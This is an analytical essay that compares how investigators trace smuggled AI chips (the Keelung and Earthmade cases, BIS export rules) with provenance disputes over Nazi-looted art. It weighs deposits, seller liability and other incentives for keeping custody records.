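The task force set aside about 500 of the Munich works fairly quickly. Some dated from after 1945, for instance, and others had come from German public museums, which the Nazis had purged of modern art. About 500 others remained under suspicion. After two years, the task force had shown that five had been looted. The German Lost Art Foundation then took over the research, and the final total was 14, less than 1 per cent of the collection. Germany returned the last of them in 2021.

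The Kunstmuseum Bern, which inherited the collection, published its own classification that December. It kept nearly 1,100 works that had gaps in their ownership records between 1933 and 1945 but no other sign of looting. It gave up its claim to another 29 that had both gaps and suspicious circumstances, though for most of these it wanted more research before deciding who should have them.

The 14 works are a minimum, since about two thirds of the collection remains unresolved. Many of the works are prints and drawings, which are difficult to match to a short entry in an old inventory, and several people who could have explained the gaps died long before anyone asked them. Hildebrand Gurlitt's business records also contain false entries. Chip investigators should find it easier to identify hardware, but they are no more likely to find honest business records.

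### Records for tracing a chip

An investigator who recovers a server in China can trace its chain of custody from both ends. The manufacturer's sales records identify the first buyer, and the place where the server turned up points to the last holder. The investigator then has to connect the two. The table lists the main records.

| Record | What it can show | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number on a recovered server | The first buyer, through the manufacturer's records | The label may come from another machine, and few servers leave China again |
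| Invoice | The stated seller, buyer and price | The conspirators can write whatever they like |
| Bank transfer | Who sent the money | The payer may be another shell company |
| Customs data | When a shipment crossed a border | The description may be false and need not include serial numbers |
| Company register | Shared directors, owners and addresses | A stand-in may hold the shares |
| Messages | What the people involved knew | Investigators usually have to seize a phone |
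| Chinese procurement notice | The final buyer, the model and the quantity | It rarely identifies individual chips |

The records are most useful when they contradict each other. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two people connected with ALX Solutions, a California company, with illegally sending chips to China. The complaint, quoted in The Washington Times (2025), alleges that ALX shipped to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia but received no money from the companies named as its customers. It alleges that companies in Hong Kong and China paid instead, including one that paid $1 million in January 2024. These payments suggest who the real customers were. The US Department of Justice also says that the defendants' phones contained messages about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade US law, which could help show what the defendants knew.

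Without a serial number, an investigator may have many possible routes to choose from. Suppose a procurement notice shows that a Chinese university bought eight H200s, and customs data list 20 earlier shipments that could have supplied them. With nothing else to go on, each has a 5 per cent chance of being the source, or odds of 1 to 19. The investigator then finds that the university's supplier paid one of the exporters. If such a payment would turn up 80 per cent of the time for the true source but only 4 per cent of the time for any other exporter, the new odds are

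(1 / 19) × (0.80 / 0.04) = 20 / 19

or about a 51 per cent chance. A second record of the same strength, from a separate source, raises the odds to 400 to 19, which is about 95 per cent. This is why researchers insist on a second source. One good match can leave a strong suspect who is almost as likely to be the wrong one.

### The Keelung case

Taiwan's largest published smuggling case gives an unusually full account of a route. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung brought charges over an order for 130 Supermicro servers containing Nvidia's B300 accelerators. The prosecutors say that 74 of the servers reached China. According to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), 50 of them went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan. The account therefore covers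 the whole order:

50 + 16 + 8 + 56 = 130

Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* describes the safeguards the group allegedly got around. Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary sold the servers only to approved buyers, who had to sign an agreement not to resell them to customers in China. Orders of eight or more also required an inspection by both Supermicro and Nvidia. Flying Tiger Technology, a trading firm, won approval, ordered the servers through a Supermicro distributor, and declared it would use them itself in a Taiwanese data centre.

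The fullest account of the evidence is a Central News Agency report by 王 (2026), *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*. Prosecutors say the data centre had too little power and bandwidth for 130 servers and that the defendants knew it. An Nvidia manager nevertheless e-mailed senior colleagues that the site check was complete. The manager also allegedly concealed that Flying Tiger could not afford the order and that the money came from a Chinese company. Prosecutors put the profit on the 74 servers at $21.2 million, or about $287,000 a server.

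| Record | What prosecutors say about it |
|---|---|
| Nvidia manager's e-mail | It reported a completed check of a site that could not run the servers |
| Data-centre capacity | Power and bandwidth fell short of what 130 servers needed |
| Source of payment | A Chinese company supplied the money |
| Japanese company | Flying Tiger controlled it and used it to break the trail |
| Delivery record | The servers came in three batches, and the last 56 were still in Taiwan |

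The discrepancy in power capacity was probably the easiest to find. A server with eight B300s draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so 130 of them would need about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. Anyone at Nvidia or Supermicro who obtained the data centre's true capacity from an independent source could have compared the two figures. The power company or the bank would have been a safer source than the data centre itself. 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* reports that the group used a fictitious lease and that the investigation also implicated people at the data-centre operator.

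According to the same report, the case grew out of a drug investigation, not an audit of Flying Tiger's records. 何 (2026), in *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人*, adds that Taiwanese customs noticed an irregularity and stopped the last 56 servers. Investigators then moved up the supply chain. On 29 June they searched Supermicro's Taiwan headquarters, the distributor and the data-centre operator, according to the Central News Agency's *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人* (王, 2026). On 24 July they searched the Nvidia manager's office and home, according to TechNews 科技新報's *內鬼抓到了！涉嫌走私輝達高階 AI 晶片至中國，輝達經理羈押禁見* (2026). The indictment followed a month later. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, calls it the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports.

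Reconstructing one link in the chain may depend more on a person's testimony than on paperwork. During the second delivery, a Supermicro sales employee allegedly hinted to a colleague that he knew the servers were going to China, and the colleague gave him a share of the proceeds to keep him quiet. Each person who joins such a scheme takes some of the profit, but can also explain the documents to police. Prosecutors have asked the court for leniency towards two defendants who confessed fully and cooperated.

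### The Earthmade case

The Los Angeles case over servers with papers for Malaysia or Singapore concerns Greg Lui's company, Earthmade Computer. Police arrested Lui on 1 October 2026. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) says he faces three counts and accuses him of using false paperwork and shipping through third countries.

Shipping papers can establish the first leg, from Los Angeles to Southeast Asia, and bank records can suggest who paid for the rest. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, reports that about $176 million of the alleged $300 million moved through wire payments. For the remaining $124 million, about two fifths of the total, investigators would need other evidence, such as invoices or records of deliveries that customers had not yet paid for.

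An FBI official also said that Lui, who has not been convicted of anything, had sold the technology to the Chinese government. Neither a customs record nor a transfer from a trading company would be enough to prove that claim about the end user. Prosecutors would need evidence closer to the final buyer, such as a contract, a message or a procurement notice. Much less is public about this case than about the one in Keelung, where prosecutors have accounted for every server by route.

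### A forensics laboratory

*Could a National AI Forensics Lab Help Address AI Chip Smuggling?* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2022) proposes that the United States set up specialist laboratories to investigate smuggled chips and stolen AI models. The proposal is based on nuclear forensics, which scientists developed in the 1990s after thefts of nuclear material from the former Soviet Union. The laboratories would belong to a national network, work with other countries, and take advice from police on collecting evidence. The paper suggests research on identifying chips by taking random samples and on detecting large training runs from a distance, although the second topic has little to do with custody.

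Nuclear forensics works because a sample's composition depends on its history. The proportions of isotopes can show what kind of reactor or enrichment plant produced it, and the build-up of decay products shows when someone last purified it. A laboratory can compare the results with known materials. But the analysis may not lead to a smuggler. In 1999, Bulgarian customs officers found about ten grams of highly enriched uranium in a car. American scientists studied the uranium, its lead container and the wax around it in great detail, but they never established who had stolen it or where.

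Investigators hardly need this kind of analysis to find a chip's origin, because Nvidia's records already show it. A laboratory would be more useful for damaged or disguised hardware. Its staff could read the electronic identity of a board with no sticker, or check whether a label had come from another machine. They could also recover logs from the small computer that manages a server, where an old network address or an administrator's account might identify a holder not named on any invoice.

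The laboratory would also need hardware to examine, and most smuggled accelerators are in Chinese data centres. TechInsights could take apart Huawei's Ascend chip because it obtained one, but examining a single server would reveal little about a thousand others. FAI's short proposal gives no budget or number of cases. A small team that could consult Nvidia's records and train investigators to preserve seized servers looks like a better first step than a national network. The network would make more sense if border seizures became common.

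### Proof in court

Art claims often end in negotiation, and a museum may return a vase because the photographs are embarrassing and its own records are poor. Chip cases more often lead to criminal charges, and prosecutors then need evidence that a court will admit. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five US prosecutions and reports that a judge excluded key evidence in one case. It does not name the case or give the judge's reason, so there is little to learn from it about which records are vulnerable. But it does show that a court may exclude the evidence for one link in the chain even when the whole reconstruction is persuasive.

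US courts can exclude evidence used to reconstruct a chain. Police may have searched a phone unlawfully, or a photograph of a serial number may come from an anonymous source, with nobody to testify where and when it was taken. Business records are usually admissible if the company made them at the time of the events as part of its normal work and a qualified person vouches for them, but a shell company that has closed may have no such person. Investigators also have to keep a chain of custody for the seized server, to show that nobody swapped its parts or labels afterward.

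Even an exact record of where each chip went may leave disputes about intent and about which rules applied. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* describes a ruling by Judge Hoyt on what prosecutors in one chip-smuggling case must disclose to the defence. The ruling in effect treated the president as part of the prosecution team, which could give the defendants access to White House deliberations about chip sales. Liz Cannon, a former supervisor of export-control cases at the Justice Department, said that prosecutors might need a Commerce Department licensing officer to testify that the president's comments had not changed the rules at the time.

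The Keelung prosecutors avoided some of this difficulty by charging breach of trust and forgery. They have to prove that the defendants deceived their employers or falsified documents, which depends less on what American officials said about the controls. The maximum sentence is five years, compared with 20 for violating the US export law. BIS can act on weaker evidence than a criminal court requires. To put a company on the Entity List, it needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company is involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy. A chain with one missing link may therefore be enough for BIS to cut off a broker's supply, even if it is not enough to convict the broker.

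### How long tracing can take

Delay does much less damage to an art claim. Python's vase was still desirable 28 years after the Metropolitan bought it, and the Couture portrait went back to Mandel's family more than seven decades after his death. A 2016 US law gave families six years to sue over art lost to Nazi persecution, counted from when they actually discovered where the work was and that they had a claim to it. Federal prosecutors generally have five years from the offence, regardless of when it is discovered.

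An accelerator can lose most of its value in that time. If its price falls by 30 per cent a year, a $50,000 chip is worth

50,000 × 0.7³ ≈ $17,000

after three years, and about $8,400 after five. The loss to export control is worse than the price suggests, because the chip has been working all along. If it has a useful life of five years and investigators seize it after three, the user has already had three fifths of its computing time, including the years when the chip was closest to the state of the art.

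The Keelung investigation recovered only the servers it reached before they left Taiwan. These 56 servers made up 43 per cent of the order and, with eight accelerators in each, held 448 chips. The other 74 were in China, beyond the reach of Taiwanese police, barely a year after the defendants allegedly planned the exports. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports allegations that cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI. If the allegations are right, some of the delay had causes other than missing records.

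Tracing chips late can still do considerable harm to a smuggling network. Brokers, front companies and corrupt employees can arrange many shipments, and their contacts remain useful after Nvidia releases a new chip. Investigators used Medici's files to trace objects he had sold decades earlier and to identify the dealers and museums that had bought them. They could similarly use a chip broker's files to find suppliers who are still selling. The proceeds also keep their value longer than the hardware. In the Supermicro case, EconoTimes reports that two of Willy Sun's bank accounts are frozen, and the $21.2 million from the Keelung sales will still be worth pursuing when the servers no longer have any use.

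## What makes owners keep and show records

Keeping a complete custody record takes time and money, so most owners will do it only if a missing record would cost them more. Suppose a record costs *c* a year to maintain, the chance that somebody asks for it in that year is *q*, and the owner loses *L* if it is missing. Keeping the record pays when

c < qL

If a company spends $20 a year on each chip's records and expects a 2 per cent chance of an inspection, keeping them saves it money only if a missing record would cost it more than $1,000. Courts and import rules have made missing records costly enough to change how some museums and art dealers behave. Owners of AI chips stand to lose much less, especially in China.

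### Title and time limits

The biggest risk for an art owner is losing the work. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a thief generally cannot pass good title to a buyer, so a collector who paid full price in good faith may have to return the work to its former owner and try to recover the money from the seller. In June 2026, after almost a dozen years of litigation, the dealer David Nahmad had 30 days to give up a Modigliani worth $30 million (Goukassian, 2026, *Dealer David Nahmad given 30 days to return Nazi-looted Modigliani painting*).

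Many civil-law countries give buyers more protection. Under Italian law, someone who buys a stolen object in good faith, with documents that appear to transfer ownership, can become its owner at once. Swiss law gives the former owner of stolen cultural property up to 30 years to reclaim it from a good-faith buyer, compared with five for most other goods.

These differences give thieves a reason to move what they steal. In one English case, thieves took Japanese works of art from William Winkworth's home and sold them in Italy to a collector, who later sent them to Christie's in London. The court held that Italian law determined who owned them because the sale took place in Italy. That sale might have ended Winkworth's title, even though the works had been stolen in England and were back there.

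Owners can also lose a claim by waiting. New York law is generous to them, since the period for suing a good-faith buyer starts only when the owner demands the work and the buyer refuses. But a court may still reject the claim under a doctrine called laches. National Law Review's *Second Circuit Holds New York's Met Museum Can Keep Picasso's The Actor* explains that the holder must show that the claimant delayed unreasonably and that the delay harmed the holder, for instance because witnesses have died. The Metropolitan Museum, which had owned the Picasso since 1952, kept it on this ground in 2019.

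### The Grünbaum drawings

Fritz Grünbaum was a Jewish cabaret performer in Vienna who owned 81 works by the artist Egon Schiele. The Gestapo arrested him in March 1938, and he died in the Dachau concentration camp in 1941. His heirs have sued several later owners of the Schieles, with very different results.

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Federal appeals court, civil case | The collector David Bakalar kept a drawing because the heirs had waited too long |
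| July 2019 | New York appeals court, civil case | The heirs won two other works, because the delay had not harmed the dealer who held them |
| November 2023 | Federal trial court, civil case | The judge dismissed the heirs' claim to *Russian War Prisoner* |
| April 2025 | New York criminal court | The judge ordered the Art Institute of Chicago to hand over *Russian War Prisoner* |
| September 2026 | New York appeals court | The judges cancelled that order and left ownership to the federal civil case |

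Much of the evidence was the same each time. According to *Appeals court voids DA seizure of Art Institute's Schiele* (Schrader, 2026), the Nazis inventoried Grünbaum's collection and counted the Schieles but did not name *Russian War Prisoner*. The works then vanished from the record until 1956, when the dealer Eberhard Kornfeld offered them in Switzerland. Kornfeld later said he had bought them from Grünbaum's sister-in-law, Mathilde Lukacs. The New York judges rejected this account in 2019, noting that no document showed a transfer to her and that Kornfeld had first named her decades after the sale.

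In 2023 the federal judge relied heavily on the Bakalar case. He reasoned that the heirs had known of their claim and delayed inexcusably, as they had with Bakalar, according to the Center for Art Law. The federal appeals court has since revived the suit. Courthouse News reports that the appeals judges thought a 2016 law on Holocaust-era art might allow the claim to proceed, and that a ruling on one drawing should not have decided the claim to another.

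The Manhattan District Attorney had meanwhile taken a different approach, using a state law for returning stolen property to its owner. His office told the court that judges had signed more than 100 orders under this law in art cases, returning over 4,000 objects. In 2026 the appeals court found that the law was meant for cases where the owner is easy to identify. The court did not decide who owned the drawing or whether the museum had checked its history properly.

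The museum's own records have not helped it. It bought the drawing from a Chicago gallery in 1966 for $5,500 and had no record of checking the provenance, although the State Department had repeatedly warned buyers about art sold after the war. In 2002 it had an intern write to Kornfeld, who repeated his story. There is no record that the museum tried to confirm that story independently. Writing to Lukacs in 1966 would have taken half an hour and, if she was still alive, might have produced better evidence than the litigation since.

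### Removing the time limits

The 2016 law, the Holocaust Expropriated Art Recovery (HEAR) Act, was due to expire on 1 January 2027, but Congress renewed it. The president signed the renewal on 13 April 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bills S. 1884 and S. 3971 Signed into Law*, 2026). The law keeps its six-year limit for claims but no longer has an end date.

The renewal also bars several defences that had defeated claims under the old law. These include laches (unreasonable delay in bringing a claim) and the argument that a holder gained title by keeping a work long enough, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Revised HEAR Act* (2026). The new rules apply to cases already under way, including the one over *Russian War Prisoner*. An appeals court in Washington has withdrawn most of a ruling against the heirs of a Hungarian Jewish collector because of the change, according to Law360's *DC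 Circ. Overturns Its Own Holocaust Art Ruling*.

Critics say that Congress has taken away judges' power to be fair to both sides. A museum can no longer use a claimant's delay as a defence, even if it bought the work honestly from a dealer who died fifty years ago. The renewal also changes the value of old paperwork. With a time limit, an owner can work out when it is safe to throw a file away, as exporters can under BIS's five-year rule, but a museum whose painting was in Europe in 1938 no longer can.

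### Who has to prove what

International agreements on art differ in who bears the burden of proof. The 1970 UNESCO Convention puts most of it on the country that lost the object. A government can ask another to return an object stolen from a museum or public monument if the object was listed in the institution's inventory, which excludes a vase that looters dug up. The requesting government supplies the evidence at its own expense and compensates an innocent buyer. A holder therefore has little to gain from keeping records.

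The 1995 UNIDROIT Convention imposes stricter requirements on the holder of a stolen object, who must return it and can get compensation only by proving due diligence at the time of purchase. A court considers who the parties were, the price, whether the buyer consulted a register of stolen objects, and what other documents the buyer could reasonably have obtained. For an illegally exported object, a missing export certificate counts against the buyer. These rules give buyers a direct financial reason to ask for papers and keep them, but the convention's effect is limited because the United States and Britain have not joined.

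The Washington Principles of 1998 are not legally binding and set no formal burden of proof. Under best practices that a group of countries endorsed in March 2024, a persecuted owner's sale between 1933 and 1945 may count as involuntary, depending on its circumstances. The practices also encourage holders to research their collections and publish what they find. A museum that ignores these practices risks damage to its reputation, but that risk matters much less to an anonymous collector.

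The European Union's import rules, which have applied in full since 28 June 2025, go furthest. An importer needs a licence for archaeological objects and parts of monuments more than 250 years old, whatever their value. To get one, the importer must show that the object lawfully left the country where it was made or found. If that country can't be determined, or the object left it before 24 April 1972, the importer may instead show lawful export from the last country where the object spent more than five years. Importers of many other objects over 200 years old and worth at least €18,000 must sign a statement that the export was lawful and keep the evidence for it.

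Under the EU system, customs can turn away an antiquity without proof that it was looted. This can also harm honest owners. For example, a family that inherited a Roman bust with no receipts may be unable to bring it into Europe.

### Whether buyers pay for provenance

If a good provenance raises the price, owners have a reason to keep records even when no court or customs officer asks for them. In *Market Responses to Court Rulings* (2016), the economists Silvia Beltrametti and James Marrone used antiquities auction results and found that buyers paid more for documented pieces after court rulings made undocumented ones riskier to own.

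A simple comparison of prices would be weak evidence, because objects from famous old collections may also be better or more certainly genuine. The response to court rulings is more informative, because a ruling doesn't change the objects themselves. It suggests that the premium depends partly on enforcement and could shrink if courts stopped ordering returns. Auction prices also leave out private sales, where buyers may care less about records.

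Governments can also reward owners for keeping records. The Antiquities Coalition's *Reframing U.S. Policy on the Art Market* (2025) recommends that US tax authorities require proof of title and ownership history before they allow a deduction for donated art. A collector who wanted the deduction would then have to produce these records, even if no investigator suspected a problem.

### Liability for a diverted chip

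US export law puts pressure on sellers and handlers of chips in a different way. General Prohibition Ten bars anyone from knowingly buying, selling, financing, storing, transporting, using or servicing an item that someone has exported, or intends to export, in violation of the rules. A warehouse or repairer can therefore break the law without taking part in the original export.

"Knowledge" includes awareness that something is very probably true, and BIS can infer it from a deliberate refusal to look. The bureau publishes warning signs for this reason, and a company that notices one is supposed to resolve it before proceeding. The warning signs in its 2025 guidance on advanced chips include buyers founded after the October 2022 controls and data centres whose operators cannot show that they have enough power and cooling. Checking for both would have been useful in the Supermicro and Keelung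 cases.

A rule that depends on what a company knew can also discourage record-keeping. If an employee writes down a suspicion about a customer, prosecutors may later use the memo to show that the company knew. A company that never asked is safer, unless BIS can prove that it deliberately avoided asking. The UNIDROIT test encourages record-keeping more effectively, because a buyer without records loses.

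BIS can fine a company for failing to keep the documents that the export rules require. This is a separate violation, so BIS doesn't have to prove diversion or intent. The maximum civil fine per violation is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. If BIS treated a missing file as one violation and used the fixed amount, the fine would be less than 2 per cent of the alleged $21.2 million profit in the Keelung case. A company making that much profit would be better off losing the file and paying the fine, so the fine mainly influences companies that don't intend to smuggle.

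### The November 2026 rule

BIS's latest rule makes several kinds of record more valuable. The bureau issued it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes it as the Commerce Department's effort to look tougher after reports that the department had ignored smuggling. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

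The licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries gives sellers there a practical reason to collect documents. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt only if the transactions are reported. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), and the exporter, reexporter or other seller has to make them, according to Morrison Foerster. A seller that stops reporting loses the exemption and has to apply for a licence, so the rule rewards documentation, as the proposed tax rule for art would.

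The second part of the rule covers remote computing. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026). Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is

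12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

H100s, or 95 servers with eight each. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

Data centres that share work over a network count together toward the limit. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of three separate sites, 2,100 in total, without exceeding the limit at any of them. An operator that was already over the limit when the rule appeared has until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

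These provisions make the end-user field in a custody record legally important. BIS expects data centres, foundries and chip exporters to check who owns or controls their customers, including indirectly. An operator can show that it stayed below the threshold if it has kept records of its customers' parent companies and how many chips each one used, but without those records it may not know whether it did.

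The foundry provisions already contain something close to a presumption against undocumented chips. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre processors unless the foundry or packaging company can show otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on companies that can count the transistors. The November rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut the presumption when BIS has not approved the designer and the designer or its parent is in a country where the chips need a licence.

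BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. The threat could persuade governments to open their files to American investigators, but the penalties could also hurt a Malaysian company with perfect records for what other companies in the country do.

### Why a diverted chip keeps its value in China

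These penalties do little to reduce a smuggled chip's value to its user. A looted vase's financial value depends almost entirely on future buyers, and selling it in New York or lending it to a museum could lead to its seizure. But a chip running in a Chinese data centre computes just as quickly with forged papers. US courts cannot reach it there, and the seller's clients usually know where it came from.

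Resale stigma also gives chip owners little incentive to keep records, because chips lose value quickly. At the rate of depreciation assumed earlier, a $50,000 chip is worth about $8,400 after five years. If missing papers halved its resale price, the owner would lose $4,200, or about 8 per cent of the original cost. By contrast, missing papers could wipe out most of a vase's value on the day the owner bought it.

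The export controls even raise the price of chips in China by making them scarce there. The Keelung figures imply a profit of about $36,000 on each of the 592 accelerators that left Taiwan. A buyer who pays that much extra is unlikely to care about a missing invoice.

Chinese companies that want licensed chips are a partial exception. The conditions for case-by-case review, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, include rigorous checks by the recipient to keep banned companies from using the chips remotely. Companies that expect to apply again have a reason to keep evidence of those checks. Large Chinese companies could also lose licences for their foreign subsidiaries, which need them too, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's (2026) account of BIS guidance from May. These incentives would hardly affect a small data-centre operator in Shenzhen with no business abroad.

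### Penalties that could work instead

Nvidia and server makers could refuse repairs and software support for chips without a good record. This would affect owners even in China, because it affects how well the chip works. If 5 per cent of the surviving chips failed at the end of each year and the owner could not repair or replace any of them, a batch would lose about a tenth of its computing time over five years. That loss matters, but it is worth much less than the extra $36,000 that buyers seem willing to pay. Owners can also get repairs from others. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China specialised in repairing Nvidia's chips. Refusing software could hurt owners more if new models needed it, though smugglers can copy ordinary updates from lawful customers.

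Forfeiture works better outside China. The US government can seize goods that someone is trying to export unlawfully, and the proceeds of earlier shipments. It can seize servers only while they are in a country that cooperates, so speed matters more than the size of the penalty. Investigators have more time to seize money. They can also take it from brokers, who may keep their profits in Singapore or California even when the chips are in Shenzhen.

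Holding sellers liable would influence the people who decide whether a chip enters the trade. A strict version would fine the seller whenever one of its chips turned up in China, which would be harsh on a distributor whose honest customer resold a server three years later. UNIDROIT's diligence test suggests a fairer version, in which the seller avoids the fine by proving that it made the right checks.

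| What a court considers for stolen art | What a chip seller could have to show |
|---|---|
| Who the parties were | The buyer had customers and a business before its first order |
| The price | The buyer paid a normal price from its own account |
| Whether the buyer searched a register | The seller looked up the serial numbers and reported the sale |
| Other documents the buyer could have obtained | The landlord and power company confirmed the data centre |

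The seller would need its file to defend itself, so an empty file would weaken its defense. The seller would also have less reason to avoid writing down suspicions, since a note showing that it investigated and got a good answer would help its case.

A deposit would put the cost on the buyer, who would pay it with the order and get it back after proving that the chip was still in an authorised place or that a recycler had destroyed it. Museums already do something similar when they bring in a foreign painting temporarily and give customs a guarantee that it will leave again. The buyer would lose the deposit if the chip went missing, so the government would not have to prove who took it.

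To cancel the profit in the Keelung case, the deposit would need to be about $36,000 a chip if smugglers were certain to lose it. If they could fool half of the checks, it would need to be $72,000, more than the reported price of an H100. A much smaller deposit could still change the behaviour of honest owners. With a 2 per cent chance of a check each year, a $5,000 deposit makes a chip's records worth

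0.02 × 5,000 = $100

a year to the owner, five times the $20 they cost in the earlier example.

Finally, governments outside China could presume that an undocumented chip has been diverted, as the EU in effect does for undocumented antiquities. Anyone reselling, exporting or repairing a chip would first have to show its history. This would have little effect on chips already running in Shenzhen, but it would make it harder for front companies to buy second-hand servers in Singapore. It would also make records valuable enough that smugglers would pay for forged ones, so buyers would need a register to check them against.

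Combining a modest deposit with seller liability looks most promising, because both apply before a chip reaches China. The other penalties mostly raise a smuggler's costs afterwards.

### Cost and fairness

Large deposits would be expensive for honest companies. A cloud provider that bought 1,000 chips and left a deposit of $36,000 on each would tie up $36 million. At 8 per cent interest, that would cost $2.9 million a year, nearly 6 per cent of the price of the chips. Companies could instead buy a bond from an insurer, which would pay the government if chips went missing. At a fee of 1 per cent, the same provider would pay $360,000. The insurer would probably charge new companies more, or refuse them. That might keep out some honest start-ups, but the insurer would have a reason to check carefully whether buyers are genuine, because it would lose money if it misjudged them.

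A presumption could be unfair to people who lose papers innocently, especially while gaps are common in lawful trade. It could apply only to chips made after a starting date, when every buyer knows which records to keep. The manufacturer could also replace some lost documents from its own sales records, which few art dealers could do for a painting from 1950.

A missing document should not lead straight to confiscation. In the decision on *Russian War Prisoner*, the New York judges objected to settling a complicated dispute through a procedure designed for simple ones, and the same objection could apply here. Officials could quickly hold up a resale over a gap in the record, but the owner should get a hearing before losing the chip for good. A hearing of several months would use up a noticeable part of the chip's useful life, so the government might have to let the owner run it under inspection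 in the meantime.

Refusing support also gives Nvidia power over the second-hand market. The company could find fault with the papers of used chips in order to sell more new ones. The US Department of Justice has opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). An independent body could decide which records are good enough, and Nvidia could be required to serve any chip that passes. Withholding security updates could expose hospitals or universities that rent computing power and don't know where their provider bought its servers, so it would be safer to refuse only repairs and new features.

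Stricter rules would also probably push some buyers in Malaysia or Brazil towards Chinese chips, which come without American paperwork. Others might accept the paperwork if it got them faster approval, and the exemption for US companies shows that BIS is willing to make that exchange. If BIS offered the same to a Malaysian company with three years of clean records, the company would have a reason to keep them clean, because it could otherwise lose the faster approval.
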